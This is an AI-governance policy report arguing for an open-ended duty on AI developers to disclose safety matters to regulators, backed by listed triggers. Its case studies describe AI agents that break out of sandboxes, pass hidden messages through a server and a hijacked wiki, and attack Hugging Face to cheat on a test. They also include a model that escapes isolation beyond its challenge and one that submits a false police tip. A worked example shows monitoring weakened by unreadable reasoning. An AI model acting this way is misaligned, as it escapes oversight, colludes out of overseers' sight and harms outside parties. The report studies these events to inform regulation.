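*From Principles to Rules* still favours starting with principles for frontier AI. It lists the assumptions behind this advice, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest. If these assumptions are wrong, a regime with more rules might be better.

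The assumptions both support and weaken the case for an open-ended duty to disclose. A regulator with little information cannot write a good list of what to report, but relying on a principle means trusting the judgement of companies that may prefer to stay silent. That is a good reason for the paper's other recommendations of close oversight and an urgent increase in regulators' capacity.

### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

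The events at OpenAI between May and July 2026 are a useful test because the company has published a detailed timeline. OpenAI was training and testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. It ran them in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers, and intended many of them to have no internet access and no contact with one another. The agents broke out of the sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

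According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents on an internal software server on 12 May, and the server gradually became a message board. On 26 May an agent used the same server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who later handled the response did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was.

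On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the server, and on 4 July their activity disabled it. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board. OpenAI then resumed its tests, and by 8 July the agents had regained internet access and made a new board.

On 11 July, OpenAI's agents used previously unknown security flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, looking for answers that would let them cheat on a hacking test called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

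No listed trigger clearly applied. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. Nobody had been hurt, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The office defended the law's narrow scope, saying SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

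The EU position is less clear, because the AI Act may not cover a model that is not on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never intended to release. However, agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. OpenAI did not call that model "pre-release", which suggests it was already on sale. The exception for unreleased models may therefore not cover the whole incident.

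### When would an open-ended duty have applied?

Suppose OpenAI had owed such a duty to a regulator that had made clear it cared whether developers could contain their models. A notice in late May would have been ideal, but it is hard to say whether the duty would have required one. Agents that should have been isolated had reached the internet and left messages for each other, which was a failure of containment whatever the cause. But models in training often look for shortcuts, and OpenAI says that most of these are simple, such as finding answers on public websites. An engineer could easily have mistaken the agents' traffic for another shortcut. And, as at Goldman Sachs, the people who had seen it were not the people who would have had to report it.

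By 5 July the case for notifying the regulator was much stronger, because agents had taken control of an internal server and then disabled it. If the regulator had applied the PRA's reasoning about Standard Chartered, OpenAI could not have waited to understand the cause before giving notice. The regulator would have heard about the incident six days before the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and 15 days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible.

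It is less clear that an earlier notice would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand what the agents were doing, so the notice would have described only an outage and a security flaw. Before the tests resumed, a good supervisor might have asked how the agents had used their access. But OpenAI's own security staff did not work this out in time, and an official with less information might not have either.

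An early report could have been useful even if it was incomplete. OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings only a day after linking its agents to the attack. A week later, it added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. It could have reported to a regulator in the same way.

Hindsight also makes it easy to exaggerate how obvious the warning signs were. Most of the timeline comes from OpenAI, which let outside investigators examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. It therefore remains uncertain what OpenAI's staff understood in May.

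The authorities seem to have heard about the intrusion first from its victim, Hugging Face. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general wrote that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI before OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but gives no dates. On 2 September, US congressman Greg Casar complained that OpenAI's reply to his questions, which he called "insufficient", had not named any agency the company had informed (Casar, 2026).

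### A research finding or a security incident?

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts over two months to pass messages to one another. The company confirmed this on 5 September, after outside researchers found the posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

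OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as an example of misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and had already published similar examples. It had handled the attack on Hugging Face as a security incident. The two cases did differ, since the attack harmed another company and the wiki looked more like a research finding. But treating them differently meant the wiki did not go through the process most likely to lead to a report.

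The wiki incident also fit the EU code's categories poorly, since posts on an abandoned website are not clearly a security breach or a serious harm. OpenAI still sent the European Commission an incident report, but the Commission would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so it is unclear whether the report was prompt.

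Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. Under an open-ended duty, OpenAI would not have had to decide whether the wiki was a research finding or a security incident, because a regulator would have wanted to hear about it either way. By August the attack on Hugging Face was public and several authorities were asking about it, so a developer would almost certainly have realised that a regulator would want to know about a second group of agents secretly exchanging messages on an outside website.

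### Other events of 2026

Anthropic reported similar problems in October. According to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic considered their impact minimal. In one case from July, a model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. According to Fortune's October coverage, the police objected that the tip had taken two months to detect and report.

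Two other cases involved unreleased models. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". In April, a researcher challenged an early version to escape from an isolated system. It escaped, then went beyond the challenge by finding its own way to the wider internet. In August, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a critical threshold in its safety framework. The company thought Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work with the model until it had stronger security. In California, OpenAI might have had to mention Astra in its next summary of internal risks, but that summary might not have been due for months.

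The last event is a trend in how often OpenAI's agents could complete research tasks without help. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, estimated that this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

| Event | Did a listed trigger in force apply? | When would a regulator reasonably have expected notice? | What the authorities heard |
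|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Not in California; arguable in the EU | By 5 July, and arguably in late May | Hugging Face told the FBI; OpenAI said it had contacted authorities, with no date given |
| OpenAI's agents take over a wiki | Not in California; doubtful in the EU | When OpenAI's leaders learned of it, some weeks before 5 September | OpenAI sent the European Commission a report on an undisclosed date |
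| Anthropic's models take unintended actions on real websites | Probably not | When Anthropic first found a case after 21 July | The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip about two months later; Anthropic published its findings in October |
| Astra reaches a critical threshold before release | Possibly, through the next summary of internal risks | As soon as test results pointed that way | OpenAI announced it in August |
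| OpenAI's agents double their success rate on research tasks | Probably not | No obvious date | OpenAI published the figures in November |

The dates in the third column are judgements, because none of these companies had a regulator with settled expectations. They also depend on the order of events. If a model had sent a false tip to a police website in April, a developer might reasonably have fixed the problem and told only the police. After 21 July, a regulator would have expected to hear about it too, because it had just become clear what agents might do once they reached the internet. An open-ended duty adjusts to such news immediately, without anyone having to amend a list.

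### Why gradual change needs regular figures

The open-ended duty does worst on the research figures. If the success rate rose evenly from March to October, it went up by about 3.3 percentage points a month. No single month's increase would have seemed worth reporting, so a conscientious employee could have watched the rate double without telling the regulator.

A periodic return would have shown the rise without anyone having to make that judgement. At the same even pace, quarterly figures would have been about 23% in March, 33% in June and 43% in September. An official could have seen the trend by the summer, instead of waiting for OpenAI to publish its figures in November.

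Such figures are useful only if the company measures the same thing each time. OpenAI's average includes tasks that involved monitoring training runs, where its agents succeeded 79% of the time, and tasks that involved writing code to serve models, where they succeeded only 25% of the time. If the company gave its agents more of the easier work, the average would rise even if they had not improved. Other developers may also choose different tasks. A law can require a common definition. Charnock and colleagues try to write one for the share of a company's internal AI use that its internal models account for, specifying possible units and proposing an average over the month before publication.

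Routinely reported figures can even reveal something nobody thought to list. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that companies report the expected computing power, length, data and capabilities of a training run before it begins. These figures should roughly agree with one another, and an official could ask questions if they did not. For example, if a developer used 10% more computing power but expected twice the improvement in capability, it might have found a better training method. Belfield accepts that surprises can still happen during training, so a report made beforehand would miss some of them.

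### Liability, expectations and revision

A list is also easier to enforce. If a law gives a developer 72 hours to report a stolen model, a court mainly has to establish when the developer knew of the theft and when it reported it. If a regulator punished OpenAI under an open-ended duty for saying nothing in late May, the company could argue for years about what its engineers had understood and what the regulator had expected.

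People still dispute written rules, though. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released a coding model, and Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute was partly about whether the rules were clear. In August the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

Another advantage of a list is that developers know from the first day what to report. Under a new open-ended duty, they would have no past letters, meetings or fines to learn from, and might report far too much or almost nothing.

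Legislators can also revise a list after an event it didn't anticipate, and a new kind of event often happens again soon. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-outs of their own within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If repeats cause most of the harm, a list that misses the first case but covers the next 20 would still provide most of the benefit.

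But revision can be slow. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or testing. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules in September. Two months later, and almost four months after OpenAI first disclosed the attack, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

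Revised lists also tend to describe the event that prompted them. OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that could get around another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This closely describes the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the wiki posts, which do not seem to have compromised anyone's confidential information, or the false tip, which a model sent to the police through their website. It would not cover Astra or the research figures either. Of the five events in the table, OpenAI's wording clearly fits only the Hugging Face attack, which was already widely known when OpenAI proposed it.

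A regulator might respond better to a surprise by asking how often such events happen. Casar asked OpenAI how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, and how many of those events it had disclosed to anyone. A regulator could ask every developer for the same numbers each quarter and learn whether such events were becoming more common, even if no single one seemed worth reporting.

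### What each method would miss

A list works best for events that somebody has already imagined, such as the theft of a model, and for changes that a company can measure the same way each time. An open-ended duty works best when people inside the company recognise that something matters but no category fits it, as with the wiki or a researcher's suspicion that an important safety test has stopped working. If a team invents a much more efficient training method, reports based on a list may eventually show its effects, but an open-ended duty could lead the company to tell the government about the method before using it at scale.

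Neither a list nor an open-ended duty would lead a developer to report something it has not noticed. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is about 1 in 35,000 records. Before the search, Anthropic did not know of these cases and so could not have reported them, however broadly the law was written.

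Signs that people see but do not understand are almost as difficult to catch. An open-ended duty might have encouraged the team at OpenAI to ask someone about the strange traffic in May, but the duty itself would not have helped them interpret it. A rule requiring staff to report every oddity would have buried the important one among thousands of others.

A duty to report could still help indirectly, because other companies can learn what to look for from one company's discovery. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI made its discovery public in July. If OpenAI had told a regulator about the escaped agents in late May, the regulator could have asked other developers to check their records in June, without revealing which company had reported the problem.

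## How could such a duty be written for AI developers?

The FCA's *PRIN 2.1 The Principles* states the UK duty in a single sentence, which a legislature could copy almost word for word. But a law for AI developers would need more detail, because they would start without the guidance and past cases that help UK firms interpret that sentence. The most workable version would bind whole companies, cover unreleased research and follow a short list of specific triggers.

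### Companies or models?

California's law applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that coverage should depend on the company rather than the model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

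They think computing power is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Automated AI research makes this problem harder. Suppose a developer uses its largest model to find a more efficient design, then trains a powerful new model with less computing power than the threshold. A law based on models has to specify whether it covers the new model, but a law based on companies covers the developer either way.

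Some dangers come from how a developer runs its business rather than from any particular model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, hire a saboteur or quietly drop an internal safety check.

A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that US banking law already has tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. An open-ended duty should also bind the parent company directly. At Prudential, the parent negotiated the AIA deal, but Principle 11 applied only to its subsidiary.

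Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to companies well behind the leaders. Those companies would still need specific rules, such as a duty to report stolen models.

### What "relating to the firm" should cover

Principle 11 covers a firm's unregulated activities as well as its regulated ones. For an AI developer, the equivalent of unregulated activities is research that may never lead to a product. A clause should name research, unreleased models and internal deployment, because a developer could otherwise argue, as it might under the EU's AI Act, that the law applies only once a model goes on sale.

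Read literally, "anything relating to the firm" includes an office lease. An AI regulator would probably have a narrower job than the FCA, so the duty could cover only matters that may significantly affect public safety or national security.

The duty would be hard to narrow further by describing dangerous research methods in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a legal definition of dangerous algorithms might itself reveal valuable secrets to foreign adversaries. A duty written in general terms avoids that risk.

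### Whose judgement counts?

Under the UK rules, a firm must disclose what the regulator would reasonably expect to hear. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a catch-all duty with a different test. Its *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) requires a company to report information that the company itself has recognised as significant for public safety or national security. The company has two working days to do so, and breaks the rule only if it recognised the information's significance and did not report it.

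This rule grew out of a 1976 case against the Virginia Electric and Power Company, which had failed to pass on evidence of suspected geological faults at a plant site. The NRC decided that companies had to disclose anything that could influence its decisions. It reasoned that no set of rules could cover every circumstance, because "information may come from unexpected sources or take an unexpected form". An appeals court upheld the decision in 1978.

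When the NRC later wrote the duty into its regulations, some respondents complained that it was vague and that cautious companies would flood the NRC with information. A draft notice attached to *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987), a memorandum from the NRC's secretary, replied that companies would not have to predict what the NRC would consider material, which it called "an arguably vague standard".

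The NRC's test is fairer to a company that makes an honest mistake, but it rewards a company for not examining whether information is significant. Standard Chartered's treasury staff did not think to mention a possible $10 billion error, and under the NRC's test the bank might have argued that it had never identified the error as significant. The UK test is the better one to apply to AI developers, provided it protects a company that made proper enquiries and recorded a reasonable decision not to report.

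### Plans, suspicions and deadlines

The FCA expects firms to discuss relevant plans before committing themselves. AI developers should do the same, because officials would find it harder to influence a training run that had already begun. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers might have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a serious risk of severe harm. The duty would apply whether the developer called it a new model, a change to an old one or a new form of training. An idea that had only been sketched on a whiteboard would be too speculative to report.

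The duty should set a deadline for reporting suspicions. The U.S. Code requires a company to "immediately inform" the product safety regulator of certain defects, and the regulations define "immediately" as within 24 hours. Two working days, as in the nuclear rule, would suit most research findings better, because a team could often repeat a small experiment in that time. The two days should start when somebody responsible for the research or its safety has good reason for concern. If they started only when the legal department heard, a company that was slow to pass concerns on internally would get more time.

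The duty should give developers a reason to report even when they are late. The Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *The Peril of the Unreported Coffee Pot* (2019) describes a US appeals court ruling that failure to report a product defect is a continuing violation. The government normally has five years to seek a civil penalty, but under this approach the five years do not begin while the company is still failing to report as required. This rule would matter for AI research, which can stay secret for a long time.

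### Who should receive the notice?

Kolt and colleagues list four qualities that a government recipient needs: secure handling of information, technical competence, the resources and authority to act, and independence. A single body may not have all the relevant expertise, so they suggest sending some information to specialist agencies, such as those for cybersecurity or biosecurity. One body should still receive every notice under an open-ended duty, because a developer with an unfamiliar problem may not know which agency to notify.

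They also propose giving different recipients different information. Details of a model's development, such as its design and training methods, would go only to government. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that had contributed information themselves. An incident report could describe what a model did without explaining how the company built it. Other companies might receive a version without the developer's name, while the government would know which developer to contact.

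The two kinds of information cannot always be separated. A better way of controlling a model may also be a commercially valuable way of training it, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. The regulator should therefore receive the notice first and discuss with the developer what others can safely see.

### Personal responsibility and penalties

A named senior executive should be responsible for ensuring that research staff can report problems internally and that the company gives the regulator the information it needs. Ordinary researchers should have to report problems only to that executive's team. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered giving reactor operators a personal duty to notify it of significant information, but dropped the proposal from its final rule.

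US executives can already be prosecuted under a broadly worded reporting law. *Compliance Lessons From 1st-Ever Product Safety Sentences* (Grooms, Kaye and Howsare, 2025) reports that in 2023 a jury convicted two executives of the dehumidifier importer Gree USA of conspiracy and failure to report defective products. An AI duty should limit criminal penalties to deliberate concealment, because the threat of prison over an uncertain judgement would lead researchers to consult their lawyers before speaking to the regulator.

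The company's maximum fine should depend on its revenue. In a case decided in 2016, the product safety law capped fines at $15 million for a related series of violations, which would be 0.03% of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion a year. The regulator could also have the power to pause an undisclosed project while it finds out what the developer is doing.

### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration written for this report and does not come from any bill or published proposal. In it, "covered developer" means a company that meets a spending threshold like Ball and Ramakrishnan's, together with its parent and subsidiaries.

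1. A covered developer must tell the regulator anything about its AI research, development or internal use of AI of which the regulator would reasonably expect notice because it may significantly affect public safety or national security.
2. This duty includes unreleased models, plans and reasonable suspicions. The developer must consider both how likely any harm is and how severe it would be.
3. The developer must give a first notice within two working days of the time when anyone responsible for the research, or for its safety or security, has reasonable grounds to think that paragraph 1 applies. It must report a plan before committing itself, and must report immediately if serious harm may be imminent.
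4. The regulator would expect notice of the following, among other things:
   - evidence that an important safety test or monitoring method may no longer work
   - a new method that greatly increases what a model can do with the same computing power
   - a plan to remove human review from an important part of AI research
   - AI agents acting outside the limits set for them in a way that the developer cannot explain or reliably prevent
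   - the suspected theft of a model or an important research method.
5. A developer does not breach this duty if it made reasonable enquiries, reasonably decided that notice was not due and recorded its reasons at the time. If it deliberately avoids learning something, the regulator may treat it as knowing what reasonable enquiries would have revealed.

### An invented research result

Suppose a developer's researchers find a training method that lets a small model match a larger one's test scores using one-eighth of the computing power, but models trained this way no longer write out their reasoning in a form that people can read. The company's monitoring system relies on that reasoning, and the share of planted sabotage attempts it catches falls from 95% to 60%.

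The researchers think there is a 1 in 5 chance that the same thing would happen with a full-sized model. The company hopes to start training one with the new method in six weeks.

California's list would not require an incident report. The small model is well below the computing threshold, it has not deceived anyone outside a planned test, and nobody has been hurt.

Under the model clause, the developer should report the result. It matches the first two examples, and a 1 in 5 chance of losing much of the company's ability to monitor its most powerful model is serious. If the team's leader sees the figures on Monday afternoon, the first notice is due by Wednesday afternoon. The team can repeat the experiment in the meantime, but it cannot delay the notice until it has tested a larger model.

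The first notice could be short. It would give the two monitoring figures, explain that they come from a small model, and say when the company hopes to use the method. It would not need to describe the method. The regulator could then ask how the company planned to monitor the new model, with almost six weeks left before training began.

If the method instead saved only 5% of the computing power and had no effect on monitoring, the team might not need to send a notice. It could record the result and carry on.

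### The open-ended duty, a list, or both?

| Design | Would it catch the invented result? | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended duty alone | Yes, if the developer recognises its importance | Covers developments that nobody foresaw | Developers begin with little idea of what to report |
| Listed triggers alone | Only if the list covers monitoring failures or new training methods | Clear and easier to enforce | Misses what the legislature did not think of |
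| List with a catch-all behind it | Yes, under either part | Gives clear rules for familiar events and still covers surprises | Developers may treat the list as complete |

The third design is the best. The NRC already uses it, with a catch-all that applies only to information that no other reporting rule covers. A nuclear company can therefore follow a specific rule where one exists and use its judgement for the rest. For AI, the list should include figures reported at regular intervals as well as events, because an open-ended duty is poor at revealing gradual change.

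The catch-all should be in a separate clause, because a court may read a catch-all at the end of the list as covering only things similar to the other items. The law should also state that a matter which narrowly misses a listed trigger may still be reportable. Otherwise, if the list covered only thefts that led to injury, a developer whose model had been stolen without anyone being hurt could argue that the legislature deliberately excluded such thefts.

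A list of matters to report combined with a general duty is more complicated than either alone, and developers would probably pay more attention to the list. The regulator would have to ask about matters not on the list often enough to keep the general duty in use.

### Is the duty too vague for US law?

The due process clause of the US Constitution prevents the government from punishing people under a law that is too vague. According to Johnson (2023), the Supreme Court often says that a law is too vague if it does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. Johnson thinks this test explains little about the Court's past decisions and gives little guidance for future ones. Nobody can therefore be certain how a court would treat an open-ended duty for AI developers.

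The most useful comparison is the case of Spectrum Brands, which was responsible for a line of Black & Decker coffee makers with handles that broke. By May 2009 the business had received at least 60 reports of broken handles, including four of burns, and had ordered a stronger design. It did not tell the regulator until April 2012, after about 1,600 reports.

The law required companies to report information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a defect which "could create a substantial product hazard". In *United States of America v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (2016), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, Spectrum argued that this was so vague that envelope makers would have to report paper cuts, in case a customer had haemophilia. The judge said that the company's due process arguments bordered on the frivolous. His advice to a company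 unsure of its duty was "when in doubt, report".

He reasoned that Congress had accepted some over-reporting because manufacturers could get the relevant information cheaply, while consumers knew nothing of the wider risk. The regulator found a substantial hazard after fewer than 20% of reports made outside a special fast-track procedure, but companies had not necessarily been wrong to send the others. An appeals court affirmed the ruling against Spectrum, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (2019).

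This reasoning fits AI developers, who also know far more than the public about the risks they create. But Spectrum had more guidance than Principle 11 alone would give. The product safety law defined a substantial hazard, and regulations listed factors to consider, such as the number of defective products and the severity of the risk. The UK test also requires firms to predict what a regulator would want to know, which is close to the standard the NRC called "arguably vague".

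The model clause is easier to defend than Principle 11's bare wording because it has a defined subject, examples and protection for reasonable decisions. A legislature could improve it by allowing only warnings and corrective orders under the catch-all for the first two years, while the regulator publishes guidance. The regulator would also have to be consistent. The judge in the Spectrum case noted that the Supreme Court rejected penalties against television networks that had no notice that, under the policies then in force, their broadcasts could break the rules.

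### Free speech and self-incrimination

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Spectrum raised this objection too, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin answered that courts are more lenient about burdens on commercial speech when they serve a significant public policy. An AI developer might reply that a research finding is scientific speech, which has stronger protection. The duty would be safest if it required developers to report facts in a confidential notice. A law that made them publish opinions about how dangerous their models are would be easier to challenge.

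The Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination covers individuals but not companies, so a developer could not refuse to report a theft of its model merely because the report might help a prosecutor. An executive who had personally helped the thief would have a much better argument against a duty to confess.

The legislature can avoid most of this problem by requiring the company itself to notify the government. If an executive must also answer questions personally, the law could bar prosecutors from using those answers at the executive's trial, much as UK law does for compelled interviews.

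### Could developers trust the government?

A developer may fear what officials will do with an early warning. ARI (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models under unspecified criteria. If a developer does not know what would lead the government to block its model, it has a reason to say as little as possible. Kolt and colleagues also recognise that recipients might misuse the information and outsiders might intercept it.

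Besides punishing leaks, the law should let the regulator use a notice only to protect safety and security, not to negotiate a government contract or help a rival. The government should also publish the grounds on which it can delay a model, and give the developer a way to appeal.

Developers could also keep their most valuable technical details on their own computers and let officials inspect them there. These measures would not fully reassure a company that distrusted the government of the day. The best protection may be for the regulator to ask for these details only when it cannot judge the danger without them.

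Developers may also worry that their reports will be used in lawsuits. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which would protect companies from legal liability arising from their reports. This protection should not extend to the conduct a report describes, or a company could escape responsibility for a dangerous experiment by reporting it.

### The incentive not to find out

A duty to report problems raises the expected cost of looking for them. Suppose a safety test costs $200,000 and has a 1 in 10 chance of finding a problem. If reporting the problem would delay a model and cost the company $30 million, the expected cost of running the test rises to $3.2 million. A company that would otherwise have run the test and quietly dealt with the result might skip it.

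Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal obligation to disclose safety tests could deter some developers from testing rigorously. Ball and Ramakrishnan have a similar concern about laws that apply only once a model shows dangerous properties, because a developer could stay outside the law by not investigating. Their spending threshold solves that problem by covering large developers whatever their tests show, but those developers would still have an incentive to avoid finding something reportable.

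The most direct remedy is to require certain tests, so that skipping them is a breach in itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers might have to disclose regularly whether they have discovered major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies, and what tests they used. A regulator could then see if a company had found nothing because it had done little testing. The model clause's rule against deliberate ignorance would also help, but it would be hard to prove why a company had not run a test that nobody required.

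Staff may also stop writing things down. The NRC deals with this partly by requiring companies to keep certain records and holding them to the same standard of accuracy as information sent to it. One respondent feared a "compliance nightmare" if the standard applied to every internal file, and the NRC limited it to the required records. An AI law could likewise require developers to keep the results of important safety tests, records of serious incidents and their reasons for not reporting a doubtful matter. Researchers could still discuss half-formed ideas without creating an official record.
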